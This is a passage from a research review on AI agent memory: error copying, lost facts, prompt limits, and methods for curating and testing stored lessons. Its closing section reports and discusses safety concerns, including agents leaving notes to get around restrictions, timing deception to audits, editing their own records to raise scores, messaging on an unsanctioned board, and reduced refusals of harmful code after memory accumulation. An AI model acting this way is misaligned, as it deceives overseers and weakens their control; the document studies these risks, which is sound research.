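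By itself, the link between similar tasks and similar outputs is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks usually have similar right answers. Xiong and colleagues ran a better test with the driving agent. The harness retrieved the same past tasks but showed the agent the correct answers instead of its own. Success rose immediately, and when the harness was storing everything or relying on the model judge, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on. This is good evidence that stored mistakes caused part of the loss and that their effect built up over time.

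The study has no condition without memory, so it can't show whether an agent that stores everything performs worse than one that stores nothing. The tasks also require only a single answer or a short program, which is easier to copy than a forty-step trajectory.

Deleting bad records helped only when the harness could recognise them. One rule removed a record if the tasks that had used it mostly went badly. When the rule used true outcomes, success rose by 3.8 points on health records, 0.9 on driving and 4.3 on network attacks. When it used the model judge's verdicts instead, success rose by 0.7 points on health records but fell by 3.0 on driving and 7.6 on network attacks, presumably because the judge's mistakes led the harness to delete useful records.

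Another rule deleted records that the harness had rarely retrieved. It removed 60 to 85 percent of the store and changed success by at most 1.5 points. Most of the store therefore had little effect on success, which suggests that size was not the main problem in these runs.

### How many failures come from wrong entries

Stored errors may account for a smaller share of failures in newer systems. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested several memory methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on household, science, crafting, customer-service and app tasks. They collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. They used a language model to compare each failure with a successful run, to find where the two diverged.

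It traced 52 percent of the failures to an entry the agent had followed, but the entry itself was wrong in only 20 percent of all failures. In the rest of the traced failures, the agent applied a sound entry where it didn't belong, misused it, or overlooked a better one. A wrong entry explained 31 of the 101 failures with ExpeL but only 2 of the 68 with Agent Workflow Memory, which learns only from successes.

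The other 48 percent of failures had no visible link to memory, and many would probably have happened anyway. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it usually solved. They froze each memory store before testing, so their counts measure how often entries mislead an agent but not whether the errors multiply.

There is some evidence that errors spread through what an agent writes. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) studied long conversations and found that errors lasted mainly because the system wrote them into memory. Repairing the memory updates worked better than repairing only the questions and feedback that the error had affected. This is consistent with the error reproduction Wang and colleagues describe, in which a bad lesson shapes the trajectories that later lessons come from.

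### Why identical agents can end up far apart

Copying can also explain why one run goes bad while another with the same model stays clean. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied this with a simple store of records about one invented fact, such as a company's revenue. At each step the harness picks eight records at random, the model uses them to answer a question, and the harness adds the answer to the store, never deleting anything.

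Five models each ran 44 times, starting with a store of nine false records and one true one. After 150 steps, 173 of the 220 stores were mostly false, 39 were mostly true and only 8 were in between, so an average would describe almost none of the runs. The outcome depended mainly on how readily each model copied a false value as more of the retrieved records contained it. Qwen3-8B ended with a mostly false store in all 44 of its runs.

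Early corrections should do more good than late ones because an early record is a larger share of a small store. The first new record makes up about 9 percent of the store when the harness adds it, and the last less than 1 percent. Chen and colleagues gave agents a fixed number of verified answers at different times, with 15 runs per schedule. Three stores ended mostly false when the verified answers came first, five when they were spread evenly, six when they came last and seven when there were none. These counts are small, but a larger repeat gave the same order.

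Admitting a new answer only if it agreed with the majority of stored records made things worse. Once most records were false, this rule admitted the false value and rejected the correction.

The experiment is too artificial to show how often real stores end up mostly false. Few agents start with a store that is 90 percent false, and most harnesses retrieve entries by similarity instead of at random. When the researchers switched to retrieval by similarity, the share of stores that ended mostly false changed by as much as 50 percentage points. The experiment does show that one run of an agent can be a poor predictor of the next, even when the runs cover many tasks.

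### Lost, crowded and outdated facts

An agent can also get worse without storing anything false. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgingBench, which tests whether assistants can still use facts they learned many sessions earlier. A generator writes a history of 50 conversations, about 122,000 tokens in total, for a user such as a researcher or a software developer. The user states the main facts in the first eight sessions. Later sessions add similar facts about other people and change some of the user's details. The assistant answers the same questions at ten points in the history, and its answers are checked by rule.

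The table shows results for seven of the ten memory systems with GPT-6 Luna, in percent. "Facts lost" is the share missing from the store at the end. "Crowding" is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on facts still in the store. "Outdated" is the share of changed details for which the agent gave a value other than the current one.

| Memory system | Facts lost | Crowding | Outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
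| All conversations kept, a few retrieved | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 22 | 85 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 18 | 35 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 |
| Older sessions folded into a summary | 97 | 17 | 4 |

Stores that kept everything lost no facts, but the agent often retrieved another person's fact or an old version of one of the user's own. Short summaries mostly kept up with changes but lost facts that had never changed. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* describes similar damage from repeated consolidation, though there the store lost the conditions on a lesson rather than plain facts.

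In one example of lost detail, a user mentioned in the fourth session being loyal to a brand of cosmetics. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40 percent of the way through to 93 percent. The summary had a word limit, and the harness cut off whatever ran over. By session 35 the brand was gone, and the agent answered that it had no such information.

With GPT-4o-mini, the notebook lost the same fact when a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. The agent later answered with a brand that the user's old roommate liked, and the reply alone would not have shown the user that anything was missing.

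Frequent changes were especially hard for the system that retrieved past conversations. In histories of 200 sessions, it gave the current value of a detail 97 percent of the time for details with six versions and 32 percent of the time for details with 30. With the whole history in the prompt, accuracy fell only from 94 to 83 percent. But even then, the agent's accuracy in working out how many times a detail had changed fell from 92 to 6 percent.

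AgingBench probably exaggerates how quickly an assistant would decline, because Zhu and colleagues packed the competing facts of 200 sessions into 50. It also tests recall of facts, not whether lessons improve later work, so its results are more relevant to an agent that must remember a customer's changing details than to one learning to use a website.

### Notes that keep the answer but not the working

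A store can also lose the information an agent needs to correct itself. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with sums such as the cost of several notebooks and pens. Kwon planted a wrong subtotal, and the model reached a wrong total. A short note then carried the result into a new session, where a user pointed out which subtotal was wrong without giving the right answer.

When the note kept only the wrong total, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 never recovered the correct one. When it kept the prices and quantities, they recovered the correct total 99 to 100 percent of the time. Padding the note that had only the wrong total to at least the same length made no difference, so the note's content mattered, not its size.

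The zero is unsurprising, since no model can redo a sum without the numbers. Comparing the bad note with an empty one is more useful. Grok always declined to answer when the note was empty but gave a wrong total 57 percent of the time with the bad note. Four of the eight models tested gave more wrong answers with the bad note, and the other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined in both cases.

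That caution depended on the models being allowed to decline. When the answer had to go into a required number field, as it often does when software calls a model, the OpenAI and Anthropic models in this test repeated the stored wrong total 72 to 100 percent of the time. When the note was empty, they never produced that number.

Kwon then tested whether one such error would spread. In each session the agent learned of one more purchase and gave a running total, and a note of at most 200 characters carried the result forward. A wrong subtotal planted in the first session led to an average of 7.3 wrong totals out of 8 with Llama and 7.0 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the planted error there were no wrong totals, so passing notes between sessions did not cause the errors by itself.

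Keeping the prices and quantities worked until the list no longer fit in the note. A correction at the end recovered the right total in about 70 percent of runs with four purchases and in none with eight. Size also caused this failure, but indirectly, because the longer list forced detail out of the note.

The experimenter had designed the templates for these notes to keep or drop the numbers. In a more realistic but still artificial test, a small model summarised a session of about 25 turns without being told which detail would matter. As the permitted summary got shorter, a second model's success at correcting the answer fell from 46 percent to zero. It stayed between 56 and 82 percent when a one-line change to the prompt asked the first model to keep whatever someone would need to redo the calculation.

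### Whether similar entries give a warning

If stores go bad gradually, it would help to detect this before the agent's work suffers. One hypothesis is that entries grow more alike as an agent keeps writing from its own notes, until the harness can't pick out the one a task needs. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay, 2026) tested this on 805 saved stores that the *Useful Memories* team had released. The stores came from 154 runs with 13 memory methods, on household, app, science, shopping and puzzle tasks.

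They turned each entry into a vector and averaged the similarity of every pair:

ρ = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × sum of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs

Here n is the number of entries, eᵢ and eⱼ are the vectors of two entries, and the cosine is close to 1 when their meanings are close. The researchers also chose 13 other measures in advance, such as how close each entry is to its nearest neighbour and how often the harness retrieves the same few entries. For each measure, they calculated how much warning it gave:

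lead = task at which accuracy began to fall − task at which the measure changed

A useful warning sign would change before accuracy falls. The median lead for average similarity was zero. The distance between nearest neighbours did best, changing a median of 50 tasks before accuracy fell, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of measures they tested.

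They then used a looser definition, which treats the first test after an agent's best score as the start of its decline. Nearest neighbours again moved closer together about 50 tasks before the decline, but the number of entries also rose at that point. Similarity measures were also no better than the number of entries at predicting whether an agent would soon fall below its no-memory baseline. Growing similarity may therefore mostly reflect the store's growth.

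This evidence is weaker than it may seem from the 805 stores, because the main test can only use runs in which both the measure and the accuracy clearly change. There were only seven such runs for average similarity and at most 18 for any measure, so the test could easily have missed a real but modest warning sign.

### When the store outgrows the prompt

Gupta and colleagues also ran much longer tests, with 5,000 tasks in a crafting game called PropWorld. They compared an agent without memory to agents with four kinds of store:

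- the 40 most recent trajectories
- a limited set of hints
- a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet with a fixed size
- a store that kept every entry and put all of them in the prompt

The last store used ReasoningBank's format for its entries but not its retrieval, which would have shown the agent only a few entries at a time. After every 250 tasks, the researchers tested each agent on the same 50 held-out tasks. They ran the experiment with Qwen3-32B and with GPT-5.4-mini.

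The store that kept everything collapsed with both models, while none of the three size-limited stores collapsed with either. With that store and GPT-5.4-mini, the agent solved 4 to 8 percent of the held-out tasks through task 2,000, then none from task 2,250 to the end.

The cause was the model's input limit of 272,000 tokens. After 2,000 tasks, the store held 258,952 tokens and was growing steadily, so it's easy to work out when it would no longer fit:

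258,952 / 2,000 ≈ 129.5 tokens per task

272,000 / 129.5 ≈ 2,100 tasks

At task 2,250, the first test after task 2,100, success was already zero and the store held 291,064 tokens. The logs contain 2,400 rejections of prompts that were too long, which confirms that the agent failed because the model no longer accepted its prompt, not because its memories had confused it.

Counting tokens would have given plenty of warning. A straight line through the first two measurements, at tasks 250 and 500, puts the store at the limit by about task 2,055. By contrast, when the researchers applied warning systems trained on the 805 saved stores, 57 percent of the decisions about stable stores were false alarms, and the systems recognised only 18 percent of cases after the agent had already failed.

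The experiment is good evidence about what happens when a store outgrows the prompt, but the stability of the limited stores doesn't rule out a slower decline from other causes. The researchers ran each combination of store and model only once, with a single task order. A success rate of 4 to 8 percent is two to four tasks out of 50, so even a halving would be hard to distinguish from chance. The harness also built the stores from verified solutions, which left the agent little opportunity to copy its own mistakes.

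Size can also matter well before a store reaches the limit, though mostly for weaker models. In AgingBench, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the full history in its prompt fell from 93 percent at session 8 to 8 percent at session 50, while GPT-6 Luna's fell only from 100 to 94. Similar facts about other people built up over the same period, so length was not the only thing that changed.

Jayaram and colleagues found a milder version of this on AppWorld. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with its full set of guidelines, but the weaker GPT-OSS-120B did better with a selection. GPT-OSS-120B solved 39.9 percent of tasks without memory, 51.2 percent with all 199 of its guidelines and 55.4 percent when the harness selected about 29 for each task. The difference between the full set and the selection was seven tasks, only slightly more than the five that the team regards as noise.

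### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leaves a different trace, and researchers can test for it by changing one thing and rerunning the same tasks.

| Cause | Typical symptom | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied errors | New mistakes match those in the retrieved entries | Retrieve the same entries, but correct their answers |
| Lost detail | The needed fact is no longer in the store | Put the original records back in the prompt |
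| Crowded or outdated entries | The store has the fact, but the agent uses a similar or older one | Give the agent all the relevant entries from its own store |
| Input limit | Success drops suddenly to zero and the log shows rejected prompts | Cap the store, or retrieve only a few entries |
| Harder tasks or chance | The agent without memory declines too | Run the agent without memory several times on the same tasks |

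AgingBench combines two of these tests to locate the stage at which an agent went wrong:

retrieval error = accuracy with the relevant entries supplied − ordinary accuracy

writing error = accuracy with the original conversations supplied − accuracy with the relevant entries supplied

If an agent scores 60 percent normally, 75 percent when given the relevant entries and 95 percent when given the original conversations, then it loses 15 points to poor retrieval and 20 to poor note-writing. The remaining 5 points are questions it gets wrong even when given the evidence.

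In one case, seven memory systems had to name the bank that works with a user's budgeting app. Six gave the same wrong answer, a bank linked to someone else's app. Three of the six answered correctly once they had the relevant entries, so they needed better retrieval. The other three needed the original conversations because their stores no longer connected the user's app to its bank.

Researchers should repeat these tests after any repair, because fixing one problem can cause another. For example, capping the store keeps it within the input limit, but the harness then has to discard some content, which may include the only line about the user's favourite brand.

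## Whether stronger models and better-managed memory remove the plateau

If long runs fail because agents copy their own errors and lose detail, the plateau may be temporary. A stronger model could write better notes, and a better harness could test them before the agent relies on them. Some researchers suspect the plateau will last, because an agent with fixed weights can look up what it has learned but may not get better at reasoning.

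So far, stronger models and better checks both seem to raise the level that agents reach, mostly on tasks similar to those they have already seen. Whether either removes the plateau is much less clear, because researchers have rarely tested the newer designs over long runs. A strong model alone is not enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol fell below its no-memory baseline by the 400th coding task when it used two older memory methods.

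### Better notes or a better player

An agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what it will need (Anthropic, *The components of agent memory*, 2026). Anthropic studied how two of its Claude models handled this in Pokémon Red, a video game in which the player earns badges by beating a series of opponents. Each model could write and reread notes in a folder.

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that after about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files and one badge, while Claude Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. Sonnet often opened a new file for each battle, item or character, and many of its notes soon went out of date. Fable wrote less than a twentieth as much text, mostly strategies and rules it had tested, and left out anything it could read off the screen.

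This comparison doesn't separate the effect of better notes from that of a stronger model. Fable 5 is much newer and would probably have won more badges even without a folder. It may also already know the game. *The Brave Wanderer*, by the hobbyist qingze, reports that Fable 5, playing the remake Pokémon FireRed, wrote down an item's name 141 turns before the game mentioned it. Each model also played only one game, as Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*.

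File upkeep doesn't obviously explain the gap either. In Qubit's example, Sonnet only created and deleted files for 17 steps, a tiny part of 10,000. Researchers could measure the value of the notes by swapping the folders, so that Fable plays with Sonnet's 413 files and Sonnet with Fable's ten, and by also running both models with no folder.

Tests with a no-memory baseline are more informative. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that memory raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833 on database questions from CL-Bench, a benchmark of learning over a sequence of tasks. Both recent models gained a lot, and by almost the same amount, but they scored about equally without memory, so the result can't show whether stronger models gain more.

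Older models may do worse partly because they use stored memories poorly, which a prompt can partly fix. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a test in which an older model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 after its instructions spelled out more of what to do. These scores don't measure whether the improvement would last over hundreds of tasks.

### Checking notes against the log

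Anthropic also tested a way of correcting notes, which it calls dreaming. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and the memory store, looks for patterns and revises what the agent has saved.

The test took place at Mt. Moon, a cave in Pokémon Red with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance are a building where the player can heal and a ledge that drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude had wrongly noted that the building was east of the mountain, so each time it left the building, it believed it had already crossed the cave. According to Qubit, Claude fell off the same ledge three times with this note in its memory, then walked back to the previous town and never reached the next city.

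Anthropic then ran the review on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, the agent went back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

This comparison is cleaner than the one between Sonnet and Fable because the model and the starting folder were the same. It is still only one example, and the review may have improved other notes too. The example also shows why an agent should keep its original records, since without the log the model would have had nothing to check the note against. But a log only records what happened, so it can show that the building is west of the mountain but not whether a lesson will hold on future tasks.

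In another of Anthropic's tests, repeated review kept helping for much longer than repeated consolidation did in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. The model built a wiki from about 350,000 company documents. IT之家 reports that its answers to 25 questions met 13 percent of the grading criteria after two review sessions and 48 percent after 128. But answers using search alone met 54 percent, and those using both search and the wiki met 61 percent. The documents stayed the same, so the model could always go back to a correct source, an advantage that an agent learning from its own attempts does not have.

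### Puzzles that come back

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a stream of tasks for directly comparing stored notes with weight updates. The tasks are coloured-grid puzzles from ARC, the kind that ARC-AGI Stream imitates. The stream has 25 rules, and each appears eight times, often after a long gap. The grid is new each time, so an agent can't reuse a stored answer but could solve the puzzle at once if it had stored the rule.

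The agent sees only the input grid and a label for the rule. It can buy up to eight demonstrations and submit up to eight wrong answers, at a cost of one point each. A puzzle it fails costs the full 16 points. The researchers compare each agent with a copy whose memory they wipe before every puzzle:

share saved = (cost with memory wiped − cost with memory) / cost with memory wiped

If the copy with its memory wiped uses 8 points per puzzle and the agent with memory uses 6, memory saves 25 percent. After the stream, the researchers froze each agent and gave it 100 new grids that followed the 25 familiar rules and 100 puzzles with rules it had never seen. The table shows the percentage saved on familiar rules by the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

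| What carried over between puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the agent chose to keep | −1 | 12 |
| Notes, with instructions to keep one program per rule | 3 | 74 |
| Demonstrations, stored and replayed automatically | 37 | 44 |
| Programs, stored and rerun automatically | 65 | 81 |
| Weights trained to imitate GLM | 57 | – |

When GLM and Qwen chose for themselves what to keep, both saved less than a few lines of ordinary code that replayed old demonstrations did. GLM did far better once it had instructions to write, test and reuse a program for each rule, so its original problem was mostly what it chose to keep. The same instructions barely helped Qwen, which suggests that good memory management depends on a capable model. Qwen did save 34 percent when GLM wrote its notes and both had the instructions, so it could make some use of good notes even though it couldn't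 write them.

The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports similar mistakes by a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, in tests with three harnesses. In one, hermes-agent, the stored skills reached the model nearly all of the 175 times a rule came back, but they held general advice and saved almost nothing. In another, the agent never created its long-term store in 600 sessions. After the researchers told the agents to keep one runnable program per rule, the agents saved between 17 and 62 percent of what a perfect memory could have saved.

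Stored rules help only if the agent sees them. Lorica describes a harness that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but showed the agent only six entries, which it chose before it had seen the puzzle. The right rule was in the store on 154 occasions when a puzzle returned, but the agent saw it on only 40 of them (26 percent). Judged by its scores alone, the agent would seem to have stopped learning. Looking up rules by puzzle label would presumably have fixed most of the problem.

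These failures support the view that part of the plateau comes from poor design, but they concern familiar rules. On unfamiliar rules, GLM saved nothing when it chose its own notes and 7 percent with the instructions, which is within the noise. Eight visits per rule are also too few to show whether a good store eventually declines.

### A curator that learns from later tasks

In the Mt. Moon test, the model checked a note against the past. Other designs judge a lesson by its effect on further tasks. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, trained a second model, the curator, to manage the skills of an agent whose own weights stayed fixed. Training works like this:

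1. The store starts empty, and the agent attempts the first of a group of related tasks.
2. The curator reads the trajectory and the agent's own guess at whether it succeeded, then adds, changes or deletes skills.
3. The agent attempts the next task with the skills that a keyword search finds, and the cycle repeats to the end of the group.
4. A training algorithm compares several runs through the group and makes the curator's choices in the better runs more likely.

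The reward for each run is

reward = success on later tasks + valid edits + 0.1 × quality + 0.05 × brevity

The first term is the share of tasks solved, excluding the first task, which the agent attempts without skills. The second is the share of the curator's edits that work as commands. The third is a language model's score for the quality of the skills, and the last discourages the curator from copying whole trajectories.

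On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B solved 47.9 percent of tasks without memory, 53.1 percent with an untrained curator and 61.2 percent with a trained one. The trained curator also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 66.4 to 80.2 percent, although it had not been trained with that model. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.3 percent when managing its own skills, about the same as with the curator, which has only 8 billion parameters. When the curator was trained on random sequences instead of related tasks, Qwen's success rate was 57.3 percent, so about half of the benefit of training came from feedback on how the curator's skills affected similar tasks.

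This design needs many groups of related practice tasks and two and a half to five days of training on 16 high-end processors. After training, the curator can work from the agent's own guesses about whether it succeeded. However, nothing tests an individual skill before the agent uses it, so the system relies on the curator's trained judgement.

The main results are averages over 140 ALFWorld tasks and similar test sets, so they can't show whether performance peaked and then fell. That matters because the curator shifted during training from adding new skills to editing old ones, and repeated editing did the most damage in *Useful Memories*. A model that has learned from the consequences of its edits may avoid that damage, but testing this would take a stream of several hundred tasks.

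### Skills that must pass a trial

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses trial runs instead of training to improve an agent's skills. A "meta agent", which runs on the same model as the agent doing the tasks, works on one skill at a time. It reads the record of earlier versions, runs the current skill and works out from the trajectories why attempts failed. It then writes and runs one or two new versions. A separate reviewer, which can't see the meta agent's reasoning, rejects any version that changes nothing important, that the agent never opens or that is unusable as written. The meta agent picks the next version from those that pass, and stops after at most four new versions.

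The instructions for this procedure are also a skill, so the meta agent can improve them the same way. It scores new instructions by how much the skills written with them improve performance.

With GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks, the agent solved 45.5 percent without skills, 56.4 percent with human-written skills and 60.7 percent with Skill∞. In the earlier *SkillsBench* results, by contrast, skills that models wrote before attempting a task lowered their scores. Most of the gain came from the trials, since the agent reached 55.9 percent with the original instructions. Improving those instructions added the other 4.8 points, with large gains in mathematics, media and software engineering but lower scores in three of the eight subject areas.

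With Skill∞, the agent also succeeded 30.5 percent of the time on 19 tasks that it could not solve alone or with human-written skills. Earlier studies mostly found improved consistency rather than success on tasks that had been out of reach.

The method needs an automatic checker for every task, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits where it can work. They did not run a long task stream, but they varied how many new versions of each skill were tried. Success rose from 47.5 percent with one new version per skill to 82.5 percent with eight, and had not levelled off. However, they ran this test only on tasks where the standard four versions had already helped substantially, which made a rising curve more likely. Eight versions is also far fewer than the hundreds of updates after which other stores declined.

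### Trying to prove a lesson wrong

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, proposed the strictest check. They treat each lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how to verify it. The harness adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's results with and without it on three sets of cases:

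- 8 cases where the lesson should help
- 16 cases designed to expose its limits, such as tasks that look similar but need something else
- 16 cases that the agent could already solve

Suppose the lesson is to filter a shop's order list by date. The first set might include a request for orders from last March, the second a request for a customer's first ever order, which a date filter could hide, and the third tasks the agent used to get right. The harness keeps the lesson only if it raises the average score on the first set by at least 3 points, fails on no more than 5 percent of the second, and lowers the score on the third by no more than 1 point. One clear failure in 16 is 6 percent, enough to block the lesson. If a useful lesson fails only in one identifiable kind of case, a model narrows its conditions once and the harness retests it. Otherwise the harness rejects it.

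In one run, the harness kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 passed the first test, which checked whether a lesson helped with its intended tasks, but not the others. These 101 lessons failed on 23 percent of the cases designed to expose their limits. A harness that used only the first test would have stored them, which is good evidence that such a test misses many harmful lessons.

The gain in success is harder to interpret. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the method solved 39.8 percent of WebArena tasks, compared with 26.4 percent for ACE on the same model. It still solved 37.4 percent when Tang and colleagues removed the second set of cases and 38.2 percent when they removed the third, so most of the lead over ACE must come from other differences between the systems. The main comparison also lacks a no-memory run in the same harness, and 39.8 percent is well below the 54.8 percent that Ye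 and colleagues' agent reached on WebArena without memory.

The checks need a reliable verdict on every case. Replacing the automatic checkers with a language model's judgement cut success to 36.7 percent. The checks could also require 240 test runs for every task, unless the harness reuses some of them, because it can propose three lessons after an episode and the agent attempts each lesson's 40 cases both with and without the lesson.

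The harness keeps monitoring lessons after storing them and stops retrieving those that cause repeated problems. This should guard against a late decline better than a single test at the start. But the main results are overall success rates, which don't show how the agent's performance changed as the store grew.

### Whether some learning needs new weights

Better memory management can improve what the agent reads, but the agent still has to understand and apply it with its existing abilities. Tao and colleagues accept that their gains are bounded while the underlying model stays fixed. Some writers therefore expect that lasting improvement will require changing the weights. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes the goal as a remote worker that learns every day, perhaps by updating its weights each night.

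*Continual-ARC* provides the most direct evidence for this view. As Qwen attempted puzzles, GLM, which had expert instructions that Qwen couldn't see, supplied the reply it would have given at each point. Between puzzles, a training algorithm adjusted a small set of added weights to make Qwen's replies more like GLM's. Qwen then spent 29 percent less than before on rules that neither the stream nor the training had covered, while notes and stored programs saved little or nothing. Lorica reports that its success rate on unseen rules rose from about 18 to 62 percent when it had two users' puzzles to learn from.

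That is a large gain in general ability, but it came from a stronger teacher, which the best models don't have. Lenton and colleagues also tried training the model on its own results or outputs, without success. Lorica adds that part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness, which a stronger model could already do. The experiment shows that weights can retain improvements that notes did not, but it doesn't show that an agent can teach itself this way.

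The usual reply, set out in the essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, is that models may not need new weights if they get good enough at learning from the prompt. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model with a large enough prompt could read all six months of its own work before each task.

Some of the measurements support this. Full records often worked better than written lessons, and GPT-6 Luna still answered 94 percent of AgingBench's questions with 50 sessions in its prompt. But six months of records can be too long for a prompt. In Zhu and colleagues' coding tests, a trajectory averaged about 25,600 tokens, so a million-token prompt would hold about 39 of them. An agent that did ten such tasks a day would fill it in four days. Until prompts become far larger, the agent has to select or summarise its records, and either can fail.

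Fixed weights also limit an agent less than they might seem to, because it can store working programs, and running a program takes much less ability than inventing it. GLM saved 74 percent on familiar rules this way. But nobody seems to have successfully stored whatever makes an agent quicker to find a rule it has never seen.

A fairer test would train one copy of a strong model on a long series of the model's own episodes, give another copy well-checked notes from the same episodes, and keep testing both on unfamiliar tasks. If only the copy with notes levelled off, its fixed weights would be the likely cause. If both did, the agent would probably have learned what it could from those episodes.

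## Whether learning across episodes makes agents less safe

An agent's notes may change its behavior even when they barely improve its performance, so some safety researchers see adding a memory store as an important change. But a store of text is easy to inspect and revert, and an agent that learns little may not learn much that is dangerous.

### Acting on later episodes

If the harness wipes everything after each episode, even an agent with goals for later episodes has few ways to influence them. A memory store gives it one, because each episode now produces two things:

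(outcome, new store) = episode(task, old store)

A myopic agent, which ignores later episodes, would consider only the outcome of the current one. A non-myopic agent might also try to influence what is stored for later episodes. For instance, it might accept a worse result now in order to leave a note that helps a later copy get around a restriction.

A persistent store lets an agent pursue plans across episodes but doesn't give it a motive to. Memory systems do push models to look beyond the current episode by prompting them to write notes that will be useful later, and SkillOS rewarded a model in training for the effect of its edits on later tasks. That is still far from an agent pursuing plans of its own. The main experiments on memory and safety don't test for such plans, because they measure whether notes change an agent's behaviour, not whether the agent acts in order to change its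 notes. A more direct test would let an agent give up part of its current score to leave something useful in the store, and check whether it did so less often after being told that the harness would wipe the store.

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) argues that memory would also make long deceptions possible, because an agent must keep track of what it did and what it told people. An agent that remembered past safety audits might learn when to expect the next one. As early evidence, DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people roughly three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a very crude form of memory, so this is weak evidence about memory that lasts for months.

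### Goals that change after testing

Developers choose the data they train a model on, but a deployed agent learns from whatever it encounters on the job. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, compares such an agent to people who are paid by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. The post also predicts that agents will reflect on their goals when instructions conflict or a situation is new. An agent with a memory store can save its conclusions and act on them from then on.

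The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* explains how this could happen while an agent's weights and stated goals stay the same. An agent that aims to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, and it would then apply the same goal very differently. The essay's evidence is anecdotal, mainly reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but it notes that researchers could already test for such changes with existing memory systems.

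If many copies of an agent share a memory store, one copy's conclusion can reach all of them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the researcher Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread more readily than others, because a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on. Agents may also share information through channels nobody set up for them. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

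Learning across episodes makes safety testing harder because some of the learning happens after the tests. Testers could write artificial notes for the agent, but it would be hard to imitate months of real ones, in which each entry depends on how earlier entries affected the agent's actions.

### Why readable memory may limit the risk

The best argument for less concern comes partly from the same writers. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers all the risks it discusses much more severe if what the agent learns is unreadable and can take it arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. Storing what the agent learns as text avoids much of this, because a monitor can search the notes for worrying changes in goals, a filter can block an entry before the agent reads it again, and an operator can delete the store to get the tested agent back. Learning in the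 weights is much harder to undo, and information that developers believed they had deleted can sometimes be recovered.

DeChant adds that an agent's own history is unusually easy to control because it exists only in the memory store, whereas an agent with internet access can look up almost any fact or skill that its developers left out of its training. To keep this control, DeChant proposes that people should be able to read, add and delete memories and detach them from the rest of the system, and that agents should not be able to edit them. An agent that can edit its own records, and is scored on them, might change them to raise its score. ReasoningBank comes fairly close to following the rule against editing, while Dynamic Cheatsheet has the agent edit its memory after every question.

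The small measured gains also support this view. If notes barely help an agent with the job it is trying to learn, they are unlikely to make it much better at deceiving people or evading controls. Steven Byrnes, whom the LessWrong post quotes, also argues that no agent could develop entire new fields of knowledge through its prompt alone.

This is a reasonable argument about new abilities, but many kinds of harm don't require any. An agent that can already delete a database can cause harm just by no longer asking first. An agent could also easily copy everything it has learned as text into a new agent, a drawback that weights don't have.

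### Unsafe behaviour after harmless work

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to describe an agent changing itself in ways that lead to unintended harm. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote strategies from its attempts. Without memory, it refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With its strategies in the prompt, it refused only 54.4 percent, and the share of requests on which it did the harmful task rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. (In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor succeeded.)

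The agent had only been fixing bugs, so nobody had rewarded it for anything harmful. But the experiment used only one model, and it compared a prompt full of strategies with one that had none, so the extra text might have made the agent less cautious regardless of its content.

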